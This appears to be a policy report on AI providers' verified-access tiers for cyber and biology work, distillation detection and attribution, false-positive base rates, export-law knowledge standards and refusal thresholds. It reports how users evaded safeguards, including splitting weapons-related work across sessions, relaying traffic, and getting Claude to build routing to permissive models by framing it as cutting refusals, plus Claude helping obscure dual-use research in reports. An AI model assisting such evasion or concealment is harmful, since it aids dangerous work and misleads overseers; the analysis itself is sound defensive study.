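| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

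Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. For Defense Access, applicants pass Anthropic's usual identity check and describe their security work. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs an outside credential, such as recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. If it has none, it can offer a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services and a redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But applicants only have to attest to their own security controls, which for the upper tiers include background checks on staff.

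Even the highest tier of access excludes extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, and Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows. Approval initially covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, who may not prompt it themselves. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

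OpenAI's counterpart for cybersecurity is Daybreak. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to prove its identity and the applicant's authority to act for it. The research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics and clinical work. The customer must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. OpenAI offers its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, through a separate application.

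In August 2026 Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards.

### Two requests and three askers

Suppose a user uploads a web application's source code and asks Claude to find and repair its security flaws. Anthropic lets any customer, without verification, review code and patch known problems. This help could also aid an attacker, because a repair shows where the flaw was, but refusing it would leave many flaws unfixed.

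If the user then asks for a working demonstration that breaks in through the flaw, Claude may block the request. The user would need Defense Access to confirm that the flaw is real, or Red Team Access to develop an exploit. Running the demonstration against a live system also requires the owner's permission, and the code can't show whether the user has it.

A hospital checking its own patient records system would get the review and the patches like anyone else. If Claude blocked its security team, the hospital could apply for Defense Access as an organisation. If it relied on outside testers, the testing firm would have to apply instead.

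An unknown individual gets the same ordinary help and can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID, but cannot get Red Team Access. Having the code proves little about this person, because anyone can download open-source software that thousands of companies run.

A government testing team at a defence institute can apply for Red Team Access if the provider serves its country. It must name its team and leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and supply evidence of its skills. Anthropic forbids using Claude to develop weapons, so it matters whether the code runs the institute's payroll or a missile. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to adapt an open-source autopilot for a guided rocket. The group hid the software's purpose and divided the work among many sessions, and the safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. After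 a test firing that apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Debugging an autopilot is normal engineering, so a reviewer who saw only one session might have had no reason to stop it.

Suppose a user supplies the published genome of a virus. The sequence is public, so the provider has to judge the requested analysis. Identifying the strain, or checking that a diagnostic test still detects it, is routine public health work. Predicting which changes would help the virus spread between mammals is close to what Anthropic most wants to block, although health agencies need the same knowledge to recognise a dangerous natural variant.

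A hospital identifying a patient's strain is doing clinical work, which Fable 5 has supported more fully since August. But the request also looks like virology, so the classifier could still divert it. OpenAI's biology programme would suit the hospital well, because it covers clinical work and genomics and the request's purpose clearly fits a hospital.

Individuals have less access for biology than for cybersecurity. A student can get an explanation of how genomes work, but Fable 5 would pass a request for professional analysis to Opus 5. OpenAI's biology programme admits only organisations, so an independent biologist cannot use it, whereas an independent bug hunter can verify with a passport. The difference is defensible because the harm from biology can be more severe. Nobody can recall a virus once it is released, while a software company can usually patch a flaw after an attack.

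The defence institute's affiliation is ambiguous. Armed forces have good reasons to study infectious disease, including vaccines for their troops, and OpenAI's approved uses include medical countermeasures. But Anthropic counted the military setting against the virology grant application. A provider would do better to ask the institute who supervises the work and whether it will publish the results than to approve or refuse the request based on the affiliation alone.

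### How much the models help

Strict screening is easier to justify if the model gives harmful users something they could not get elsewhere, which researchers call "uplift". Hong and colleagues (2026) tested for uplift in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

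This is good evidence that a chatbot of that period could not turn an amateur into a competent virologist. But a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, and its models were more than a year old by the end of 2026. The trial also did not include trained scientists, who have the laboratory skills that novices lack and might gain more from help with planning and analysis.

Anthropic's statements about its newer models are more worrying and not entirely consistent. In August 2026 it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that the actor could not find anywhere else. A month later it wrote only that it could no longer rule out that current models would meaningfully help a sophisticated user. Its formal thresholds fall somewhere between these two statements. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, for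 help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

The evidence of capability is firmer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This supports Anthropic's policy of allowing code review for everyone but exploit development only for verified organisations.

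### The September 2026 biology cases

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. The classifier fully stopped the work in only one case, and only at first, although press coverage described the efforts as blocked.

The grant application from May had a military setting, though the applicants appeared to be civilians. They proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not sell Claude. The platform's developer sent traffic through the United States and used a service that stored no prompts. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions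 to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had described the task as reducing excessive refusals. Anthropic later saw Claude editing the project's research outputs, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function. Anthropic inferred that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited this person to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was mainly clerical. File labels suggested that the researcher's group probably had physical samples of the virus.

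The safeguards did not stop the other three. Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge of immune evasion could help strengthen one. Fable 5 passes flagged biology questions to Opus 5, so users can still get this much help after a transfer. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

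Anthropic concluded that state-linked researchers are doing significant dual-use work with Claude and routinely evading its controls, often knowing that the work is dual use. It does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, countries and institutions because identifying them could put them in danger. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* gave the company's uncertainty about their aims as another reason.

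Anthropic has strong evidence of evasion, since it could see false locations, shared relays and randomly generated email addresses, but these facts are weak evidence of a harmful purpose. A scientist in a country where Anthropic refuses to sell Claude has to hide to use it, even to study malaria. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity tied to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, but scientists also conceal unpublished work from rivals. Because Anthropic withheld the details, outside biologists cannot tell which explanation is more likely.

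Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for breaking the regional rules, so it never had to decide whether their biology work alone would have justified a ban. It would have to decide that for a similar researcher in a supported country.

### Judging content without knowing intent

These cases support a general argument against relying on screening. An honest user and a capable dishonest one can send the same text, so a provider that screens by content must either allow both requests or block both. Anthropic accepts this for advanced biology, where it says "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

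Screening is still useful despite this argument. Some requests have so little legitimate use that refusing everyone blocks almost no legitimate work, and some users state their bad intentions openly. Screening also forced the bird flu researcher to use weaker models. Its limits matter most for the many requests that both good scientists and competent attackers need to make.

Anthropic replies that account history and verification provide some of the information missing from a request's text. History can reveal that a user has split a project into innocent-looking requests, as the Yemeni group did. Verification links the account to an institution whose work the provider can look up, and to a person who has something to lose. Anthropic also suggests that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities.

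But both kinds of evidence can mislead. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account's good history was not their own. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to replace their keys at least every seven days, which would have shortened that attack. Another attacker linked to the group claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. Applicants for verified access can show Anthropic a public record of such rewards as supporting evidence.

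Biopreparat is a harder case because most of its scientists would have passed an honest check. They held real posts at institutes and believed their work was peaceful. To find out what the work was for, a provider would have needed to know who was funding it and where the results went, and the scientists could not have provided that information.

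## When an account is distilling a model

A provider cannot see what a customer does with its model's answers, so it has to infer from account activity whether the customer is distilling the model.

In its original, narrower sense, distillation meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger model assigns to its possible outputs, as Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that API customers cannot do this, because providers don't reveal the necessary information. Customers can instead send the stronger model a large set of prompts, discard the bad answers and train their own model to reproduce the good ones, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They can also have the stronger model grade their own model's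 attempts and use the grades as rewards in later training.

The most useful answers for distillation include the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic and Google normally show users only a summary, and copiers put much of their effort into getting the full trace.

### Lookalikes

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as "an industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. Its contractual ban on building competing models is broader, covering work at any scale, whether secret or not. Several ordinary activities can resemble either kind of copying in a provider's logs.

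A developer distilling its own model is the easiest case to rule out, because it needs nobody's permission and normally uses its own computers. Lambert thinks Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus.

Distilling another company's model is also legitimate if the owner allows it. Google Cloud sells distillation services, but copying Gemini without permission breaks Google's terms, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The American developer Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, on data from Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2.5. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs in this way.

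Generating synthetic data for a narrow tool is much harder to distinguish from distillation. The pump laboratory would send thousands of similar prompts on one subject and save every answer, as someone copying the model would, but its small inspection model could not replace Claude. The range of subjects does not distinguish the two uses either, because Anthropic treats heavy traffic concentrated in a few areas as a sign of copying, whereas Google inferred an attempt to copy Gemini from the breadth of the questions. The provider may have to ask the laboratory what it is building.

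Benchmark testing also produces bursts of nearly identical prompts. A tester who asks a model 1,000 questions ten times each sends 10,000 prompts in one format, probably on mathematics or coding, and may ask for the reasoning every time. The provider can compare the questions with published tests, but a match does not rule out distillation. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu built hacking challenges from public vulnerability datasets and then used American models' solutions for distillation.

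Heavy use for another purpose can show almost all the signs of distillation, including high volume, repeated instructions and false accounts. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play fictitious people on more than 20 dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. It worked through throwaway accounts and the same sort of resellers that distillers use. Anthropic banned the studio for deceiving the apps' users, and nothing in the case involved training a model.

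### The February 2026 disclosures

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three and the first named in the announcement, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

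Anthropic said it had made each attribution with high confidence, based on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, matching observations from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through request metadata. Metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans, and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

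Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are good evidence that accounts belong together. Metadata that matches an employee ties them to a company, although Lambert suspects that the DeepSeek accounts belonged to a small team unknown to most of their colleagues. None of this proves that a company trained a model on the answers. Anthropic later obtained evidence of such training by another Chinese developer, SenseTime, which used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic has described its evidence but has not released the account records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

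OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. It said that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The News published as *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

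Google's report, published on the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes a broader group of copiers. It attributed the attempts to researchers and private companies around the world but named none of them. In one campaign, Gemini received more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning in the user's own language. Google judged that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems detected the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

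Google also uses defences that make its outputs less useful for training another model. Anthropic's summaries of Claude's reasoning serve the same purpose. Unlike bans, these measures still give wrongly suspected customers an answer, but those customers lose some detail, which matters if they need to check how the model reached its conclusion.

### Why single accounts look ordinary

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. A programmer could reach that in a few weeks with a coding assistant that sends many requests for each task. Some accounts may have sent far more or fewer, but a per-account limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also have stopped many honest customers.

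The prompts can look just as normal. Anthropic cites one telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and support each insight with complete reasoning, which any consultancy might write. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Its case against the three companies is therefore based on activity across groups of accounts.

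Anthropic has since reported much larger campaigns. In a letter to two US senators on 10 June 2026, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of holding about 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers.

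| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
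| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

Traffic per account varied widely between campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account per day, which is a lot for a person but normal for a business with an automated service. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

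Moonshot's requests also came from real users. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding its own customers' prompts to Claude, presenting Claude's answers to them as Kimi's, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected users. A classifier that looks for artificial training prompts would have none to detect in this traffic, because the prompts came from programmers fixing real bugs.

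SenseTime obtained some of its material without needing an account, by buying transcripts from vendors who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps and services. Those users were not distilling anything and may not have known that anyone had kept a copy. Closing their accounts would punish the wrong customers, so a provider has to find the vendor selling the transcripts.

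### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even when a detector is accurate, most of the accounts it flags can be innocent if distillation is rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 24,000 are distilling its model. Its detector catches 99% of the distilling accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The 24,000 figure comes from Anthropic, and the other numbers are invented.

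The detector catches 23,760 distilling accounts and misses 240. The other 99,976,000 accounts are innocent, and 0.1% of them is 99,976. The provider therefore flags 123,736 accounts in total, and the share that is really distilling is

23,760 ÷ 123,736 ≈ 19%.

About four in five flagged accounts are innocent. The detector wrongly flags only one innocent account in a thousand, but there are more than 4,000 innocent accounts for every one that is distilling a model.

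The provider can do better by first narrowing the search to accounts that share payment cards, network addresses or timing. Suppose this leaves one million accounts, including all 24,000 that are distilling. If the detector still wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other accounts, it would flag only 976 of them, and about 96% of all flagged accounts would be distilling.

But the error rate would probably rise, because innocent accounts in that smaller pool have more in common with the distilling ones. Many would belong to the same resellers, as the pump laboratory's does. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent accounts, it would catch 48,800 of them along with the 23,760 distilling ones, and the distilling share of flagged accounts would fall to about 33%. To know how far to trust its detector, a provider has to measure the error rate on reseller traffic, because a low rate among ordinary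 subscribers is weak evidence of a low rate there.

A provider that misjudges a group may also remove hundreds of people at once, for example by mistaking a university's shared network for a copying operation. How confident it should be before removing a group depends on the harm from each kind of error as well as on these percentages.

### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

The harm from failing to detect a copier depends on how much the copier gains, and researchers disagree about how much that is. Anthropic wrote in February that the accused laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Three US agencies went further in a September advisory, calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier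 AI Models* (2026).

Lambert's February essay was an early attempt to estimate the effect of distillation from the amount of data collected. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in all. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. He still did not consider it crucial to the companies' success, partly because using another model's answers well is a research problem, and training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes the new model worse.

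Anthropic's September figures make part of this argument out of date. DeepSeek's reported traffic over two weeks in July was about 80 times the February total. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Some of that traffic was for research help and other work rather than training data, but the companies no longer seem to be experimenting only occasionally.

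The stronger argument against a decisive effect is that distillation cannot replace the reinforcement learning that developers now use after fine-tuning on examples. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from its own successes. It has to produce those attempts itself, so its developer cannot substitute Claude's answers. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation mainly helps a model get started in an unfamiliar field, and that its contribution is shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, adds that DeepSeek trained a version of its R1 model to reason without first fine-tuning it on examples. The result was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it worked. Chinese companies could also pay human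 experts to write examples, as American companies do. Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so its researcher has practical experience of the technique and an interest in defending it.

Technical tests suggest that the benefit is real but uneven. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning from three commercial models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports these results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark:

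| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The reasoning helped a great deal on the easier problems but only a little on the harder ones. The untrained model scored so low that part of the gain may have come from learning to write out its working at all. Results from a model this small are also weak evidence of what Alibaba, with a far larger model and its own research staff, can gain.

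Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked at larger students. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the student scored 94.3% on MATH, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1% against 71.5%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation could reduce the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several. It doubted that this would make up for having only a tenth of a leading company's computing power, as many Chinese developers roughly do.

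The founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is not among the seven companies that Anthropic accused in September. If the report is right, ByteDance thought distillation was useful but believed it could compete without it. But few of its rivals have as much money or data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, felt most by independent laboratories.

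A White House memo of 23 April 2026 took a middle position, stating that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can appear comparable on selected tests at much lower cost. Lebovic (2026) disputed this a day later in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. If a distilled model outperforms the original, its developer must have added something of its own, which makes it harder to explain Chinese progress by copying alone. Kyle Chan testified to the House China committee in April that the distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" the progress of laboratories that publish real innovations.

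Chinese commentators have mostly attacked the motive for the accusations. In the *Global Times* article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's industry research institute, called them an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common throughout the industry. That is true, but it does not answer the charge of using fake accounts, and Anthropic later accused SenseTime too. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper when it published the article. A commentary from Fudan University argues that Washington has used distillation to unite Congress and the executive branch behind its own agenda. This may explain the attention the accusations received, but it has no bearing on their accuracy.

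On this evidence, distillation probably saves a capable laboratory time and computing power but does not account for most of its progress. That benefit is enough to justify effort against large campaigns, but it is a poor reason to remove a customer on slight suspicion, because one small account adds almost nothing to a rival's training data. Anthropic also has a partly separate safety concern. It reports that distilled models can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. If other researchers confirm this, a copier could endanger the public without matching Claude's overall performance.

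### What law distillation may break

Contract law gives providers their clearest claim, because a customer who agrees not to build a competing model and then builds one has broken the agreement. But a company that distills a model through a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms, and SenseTime probably had no contract with Anthropic covering the transcripts it bought from vendors. Closing the accounts is also faster than suing, since the provider would have to prove its losses and then collect damages from a company in China.

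Trade secret law is less certain. It protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and a model's answers hardly qualify because any subscriber can buy them. American law also permits reverse engineering. The model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify because Anthropic encrypts it, and courts can treat misrepresentation as an improper way of obtaining a secret. Whether systematically extracted outputs count as trade secrets is still a "novel question", according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

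Copyright looks like a provider's weakest claim. The D.C. Circuit held in 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright in the United States, so a provider would struggle to claim copyright in text that its model wrote. A copier could also argue fair use, as AI companies have. In the same year, a federal judge in California accepted Anthropic's argument that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use, although he did not excuse its collection of pirated copies. That distinction could hurt a copier who obtained answers by fraud, but only if the provider owned copyright in those answers.

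The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may fit the worst cases better than trade secret law. It prohibits access to a computer without authorisation, and Just Security suggests that the use of fraudulent credentials makes it the more direct fit. The strength of a case depends on how the copier gained access. Using a stolen API key is close to ordinary computer crime. A customer who opens an account in its own name and later trains a forbidden model is much harder to prosecute, because in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court refused to apply the law to a person who misused information he was entitled to obtain. Fake accounts opened after a ban fall between these two cases. Even a strong criminal case would be hard to enforce against someone who stays in China.

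Google warns that those who copy its models may face legal action. Anthropic's February and September disclosures describe bans, technical defences and shared intelligence, but no lawsuit. Lambert wrote in February that providers had taken no action against smaller developers, although American academics had worried for years about breaking the same terms.

Just Security prefers government sanctions. It proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, then restricting their access to American cloud computing, and blocking their property and transactions if they continue distilling. The legal threshold for a listing is low, and the government would not have to settle who owns a model's answers. But a listing does little to stop a customer that hides its name. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Anthropic was still attributing millions of exchanges to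 it in the summer of 2026.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, testified in May 2025 that Congress should make intentional distillation a crime when it violates a provider's terms. Bills were under way in Congress by May 2026, according to Nathan Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* (2026). Lambert objects that the phrase "distillation attack" confuses a standard training method with fraud and the evasion of access controls. A law aimed at false identities and stolen credentials would avoid that confusion. Under Jensen's proposal, each provider could change the scope of a crime by editing its terms, and the pump researchers might face prosecution if a waterworks inspection tool were judged to compete with Claude.

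## How sure a provider must be before refusing access

In the distillation example, only 19% of the accounts flagged by a fairly accurate detector were copying the model. The provider must decide whether a 19% chance of copying justifies closing an account. American export law sets a point at which a company must stop supplying a customer, but a provider's own terms let it stop far sooner. Between those two points, the sensible threshold depends on how much harm would come from refusing a legitimate customer and how much from serving a harmful one.

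### Knowledge in export law

Many US export rules apply only if a company knows a particular fact about the sale, such as that the buyer will use the goods in a missile programme. The legal test for whether the company knew, or had reason to know, is called the knowledge standard. Under the definition BIS applies, a company knows a fact if it has positive knowledge that the fact exists or is substantially certain to occur. Knowledge also includes "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact exists or will occur. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

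The last part covers people who deliberately avoid finding out. American law against bribing foreign officials has used the same test since 1988, according to the law blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, mostly for bribes that companies pay through agents. An AI provider that sells through a reseller also has an intermediary between it and the end user.

The regulations don't give a numerical threshold for "high probability". BIS's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and judging knowledge by what a reasonable person in the company's situation would conclude. BIS thought this would change nothing in practice, because companies already treated any fact that was more likely than not as highly probable. The current definition still says "high probability", so an exporter who estimates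 a 55% chance of military end use can't be certain whether that is high enough.

A company has to start asking questions well before it reaches that point. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", signs that should make an exporter suspicious, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. If there are no red flags, the exporter may take the customer's word and has no general duty to investigate. If there is one, the exporter must inquire and then re-evaluate all the information. If the answers don't explain the red flag, BIS tells the exporter to drop the sale or submit the facts to the bureau and wait. An exporter that goes ahead anyway risks being treated as having known about any problem that later emerges.

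Some red flags carry over easily to AI. BIS is suspicious of a distributor that orders chip-making equipment, because a distributor would never use it, so the real user is unknown. A reseller that buys millions of prompts and won't identify its customers presents the same problem. The pump laboratory could come under suspicion by buying through such a reseller, even if it had done nothing odd itself.

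BIS also forbids "self-blinding", which means cutting off information that would normally reach a company, for instance by telling sales staff to steer customers away from discussing the end use. BIS usually treats such a policy as making a violation worse. Zero data retention is hard to judge under this rule because contracts with the same wording might serve different purposes. A provider may store no prompts because hospitals want their records kept private, which is an honest reason, or because it wants to avoid learning about weapons work, which would be self-blinding.

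The case of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, shows how much a company can know without any one person having put it together. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty and settled with the government for $140 million over exports to China. China's National University of Defense Technology had been on the Entity List since 2015, and Cadence had gone on selling to a buyer called Central South CAD Center, which BIS found was an alias of the university. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, sets out what the company's staff had noticed:

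- The buyer's address closely matched one on the university's campus.
- Technical staff had installed hardware at the university's sites.
- Sales staff wrote to the buyer's employees at university email addresses.
- Finance staff had found no trace of the buyer on the internet and no credit history.

Nobody alleged that Cadence's one-person export compliance team knew any of this, but the government could combine what different employees knew and attribute all of it to the company. Cadence had obtained a letter from the buyer in January 2019 confirming that no prohibited user was involved, but the letter did not protect the company. The form on which a Bedrock customer describes its intended use is a similar statement, and a provider can rely on it only until the customer arouses suspicion.

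An AI provider holds far more information than Cadence did, and no employee has read most of it. If a classifier flags an account but no one has reviewed the flag, it is unclear whether the company "knows" what the flag indicates. The definition concerns facts known to a person, and BIS wrote it long before companies had software that could read their customers' correspondence. A provider would be unwise to rely on this ambiguity, because ignoring its own flags looks a lot like conscious disregard.

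Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the government's claim that model access is an export as novel, so it is partly unsettled how far these rules bind a provider. But BIS had already applied the knowledge standard to AI in another way. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that Americans may need a licence to support the training of AI models for parties headquartered in China if they know that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS had chips and data centres in mind, and it is unclear whether a provider "supports" training by answering a distiller's prompts.

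### Suspicion under contract and proof in court

The knowledge standard sets the point at which supplying a customer becomes unlawful. A private company does not have to wait for a high probability and may refuse long before that point, unless another law or a contract prevents it.

Contracts do little to stop a provider from refusing access on weak evidence. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to end an American user's access without notice if it believes that the user has broken the terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, requires even less certainty. It lets the company warn a user, or throttle, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects that the user "may have violated" the policy. Read literally, that wording would allow Anthropic to act on a 5% chance of a violation. A consumer banned for a violation gets no refund, and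 Anthropic limits its liability to $100 or six months of the customer's payments, whichever is greater.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* are somewhat more favourable to users in the European Economic Area, though the test is still what Anthropic believes. The company must believe that a breach was *material* before refusing access, unless the law or an urgent security problem requires it to act. To end a subscription for any other reason, it must give 30 days' notice.

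A provider that was only 19% sure of its suspicion would lose under any of three standards of proof that American courts use. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that its version is more likely than not, a probability above 50%. Some claims, often including fraud, require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally refuse to express these last two standards as percentages, but both are well above 50%.

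One fair reason for the difference is that a court can take a person's money or liberty, whereas a refused customer can usually go to a competitor. But only a few companies offer frontier models, and they have begun to share intelligence about suspicious accounts. If the others also refuse a customer because of one provider's 19% suspicion, that customer has nowhere comparable to go, which weakens the case for a low standard.

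### The break-even probability

A provider can work out its own threshold from the harm that each of the two possible errors would do. Let *p* be the probability that the customer is guilty, meaning that the provider ought to refuse it. Let *W* be the harm from a wrongful refusal and *M* the harm from failing to refuse a guilty customer.

Refusing does harm only if the customer is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Admitting does harm only if the customer is guilty, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. The provider should refuse when admitting would cost more:

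*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Adding *p* × *W* to both sides and dividing by *W* + *M* gives

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

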